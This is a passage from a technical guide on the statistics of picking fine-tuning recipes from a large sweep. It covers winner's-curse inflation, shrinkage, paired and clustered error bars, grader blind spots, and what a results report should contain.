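After the last round, several finalists will usually have scores too close to separate. The developer can treat a recipe as tied with the leader if the 95% interval for the difference between their scores, measured on the same prompts, includes zero. Among tied recipes, it makes sense to prefer the simplest one that has changed the model least, as measured by KL divergence on each type of prompt. A larger change is more likely to produce unfamiliar outputs, which graders are more likely to misjudge, and side effects that nobody tested for. This argument is plausible but has no direct experimental support.

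Simpler recipes probably score about as well as complex ones. Complexity had almost no relation to score among recipes from the same stage of a search, and Chen and colleagues found much the same for the amount of training data. For seven of the ten faults, the rank correlation between a recipe's score and the size of its training set was between −0.12 and 0.11. These recipes also differed in other ways, so the results don't show how removing parts of a particular recipe would affect its score.

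In a test with 200 prompts and 25% disagreement, a recipe almost 7 points behind the leader still counts as tied. Preferring small changes among tied recipes would then select recipes that barely work. The developer should apply this preference only after the longer tests, and also set a maximum shortfall from the leader, such as 1 point.

### Finishing the 150-recipe example

Suppose the developer has already tested all 150 recipes on 200 prompts each. The starting model's true rate is 70%, the recipes' scores average 70%, and the winner scores 80.1%. The winner's apparent gain over the starting model is 10.1 points.

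The first step is to shrink each recipe's lead over the average to the part that is real, which is about 28%, as before. The table shows the scores to expect at several leaderboard ranks.

| Place | Measured score | Estimate after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| 2nd | 78.7% | 72.4% |
| 3rd | 78.0% | 72.2% |
| 5th | 77.1% | 72.0% |
| 10th | 75.8% | 71.6% |

True quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, so each estimate of it has a standard error of 2 × √(1 − 0.28), or 1.7 points. The first and tenth recipes are 4.3 points apart on the leaderboard, but their estimates differ by only 1.2 points, which is less than the standard error of either. The sweep has therefore produced a shortlist but hasn't identified the best recipe on it.

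Next, the developer rescores the top five recipes with a second grader on 1,000 fresh prompts each, which takes 5,000 more evaluations, and keeps the best. If neither grader has blind spots, the chosen recipe's true quality averages about 73.8%, one point above the original winner's. Its score in this round is about 1 point too high because the developer chose it for scoring well.

The second grader also tests the shrunk estimate, which is too high if the first grader has blind spots. With blind-spot errors of 2 points, the estimate would be 74.9% and the true figure 72.5%. A second grader with unrelated errors would give about 72.5% on average. If its scores were consistently below the shrunk estimates across the finalists, that would suggest a problem with the first grader.

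The last step is to measure the chosen recipe and the starting model on unused prompts, with a grader that played no part in the search. The developer should decide the size of this test beforehand. The original winner's expected gain of 2.8 points is a cautious figure to plan for.

### How precise the final measurement needs to be

If each model answers its own 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the measured gain is about ±4 points, so it will often include zero even when the true gain is 2.8 points. With 4,000 prompts each, the interval is about ±2 points.

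Giving both models the same prompts narrows the interval, because prompts on which both succeed or both fail add nothing to the difference. As with the gates, the standard error is then about √(d/n), where d is the share of the n prompts on which the models disagree.

| Prompts per model | Separate prompts | Same prompts, 25% disagreement | Same prompts, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.0 points | ±3.1 points | ±2.0 points |
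| 4,000 | ±2.0 points | ±1.5 points | ±1.0 point |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating in advance whether a test is large enough to detect the gain of interest. If two models answer the same prompts and disagree on a fraction d of them, the test needs about 10,000 × d prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.8-point gain at the 5% significance level. That is 2,500 prompts when the models disagree on 25% of them and 1,000 when they disagree on 10%.

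Some disagreement comes only from randomness in the models' answers, and averaging several answers to each prompt reduces it. In one example, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at 4 points with pairing alone and at 1 to 2 points with pairing and averaging.

Related prompts have the opposite effect. A safety test might contain 200 harmful requests, each disguised in five ways. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what 1,000 independent prompts would give, so an interval of ±4 points becomes about ±7. Miller corrects for this with *clustered* standard errors, which treat each group of related prompts as a unit. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, clustered errors can be more than three times as large as the simple errors developers usually report.

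*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. An interval reported as ±2 points should then be between ±3.3 and ±5. The paper's method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A developer can run the starting model twice and put both sets of responses through the whole analysis. If repeated tests show significant differences more often than the significance level allows, the intervals are too narrow.

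None of these intervals accounts for the measuring grader's consistent errors. If those errors typically shift each model's score by 2 points, independently for the two models, they typically shift the measured gain by about 2.8 points, as much as the gain itself. A claim about a gain this small therefore also needs human labels for both models. If the claim is about the recipe rather than one trained model, variation across three training seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points adds a standard error of about 0.9 points.

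### What a report should contain

A reader who sees only the winner and its score can't tell how much of the gain is real. The report should give:

- the number of recipes that the developer or agents proposed, trained, scored and discarded, including crashed runs and resubmissions
- the stopping rule, the search budget, and any change to either after results came in
- the number of seeds for each finalist, with the result for every seed
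- the exact version of each grader, its rubric and threshold, and how the scoring code treats unreadable verdicts
- each grader's agreement with human labels on responses from the finalists
- which scores guided the search, which chose among finalists and which only measured the result, with the number of times anyone looked at each held-out set
- each gate's limit, the number of recipes that failed it, and the winner's measured side effect with its interval
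- the gain on the selection set and, next to it, the held-out gain with its standard error, the number of prompts and the method of calculation

Some of these items are easy to omit because they look unimportant at the time. Hu and Tang set a good example by reporting that they wrote their analysis script ten minutes after the first run began, when 16 of 336 runs had finished. They also searched for duplicate questions and found that 12 in their held-out set appeared elsewhere in the data. Removing them changed the main differences by less than 0.2 points, but a reader could not have known that without the check.

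A judge's overall correlation, the usual measure of its accuracy, can also mislead. When a judge is used to pick among responses to each prompt, Landesberg recommends also reporting its correlation within prompts, its recovery and how often it picks the best response. For a sweep, the equivalent is the grader's error on each finalist.

When the search procedure itself is the product, Zhang and colleagues propose reporting its expected performance at several search budgets fixed in advance. If performance stays flat as the budget grows, the next developer could run a smaller search.

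### Signs that a gain is mostly inflation

A reader can first compare the reported lead with what luck alone would produce. If 150 equally good recipes were each scored on their own 200 prompts, the winner would still lead the average by about 8.6 points. A reported lead of that size is therefore no evidence that any recipe is better. When a report omits the number of recipes or prompts, the reader can't make this comparison and should give the selection score little weight.

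Gains normally shrink somewhat on held-out data. In the worked example, the original winner's gain falls from 10.1 points to 2.8, so more than 70% of the original gain was inflation, even though the recipe is a real improvement. It is more serious if the interval for the held-out gain includes zero, or if the gain holds on new prompts with the old grader but disappears when a different grader scores the same responses.

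If the winning recipe scores well above several nearly identical recipes on the leaderboard, it probably had a lucky run, and retraining it with a new seed is an easy way to check.

Side effects need the same scrutiny, because a winning recipe that falls just inside a gate's limit may have passed by luck, particularly if most of the recipes that outscored it failed that gate. A gain concentrated in one benchmark, or in responses with one distinctive form, may come from a narrow fix or from a blind spot in the judge or classifier. Reading 50 of the responses whose label changed from unsafe to safe will often show which it is.
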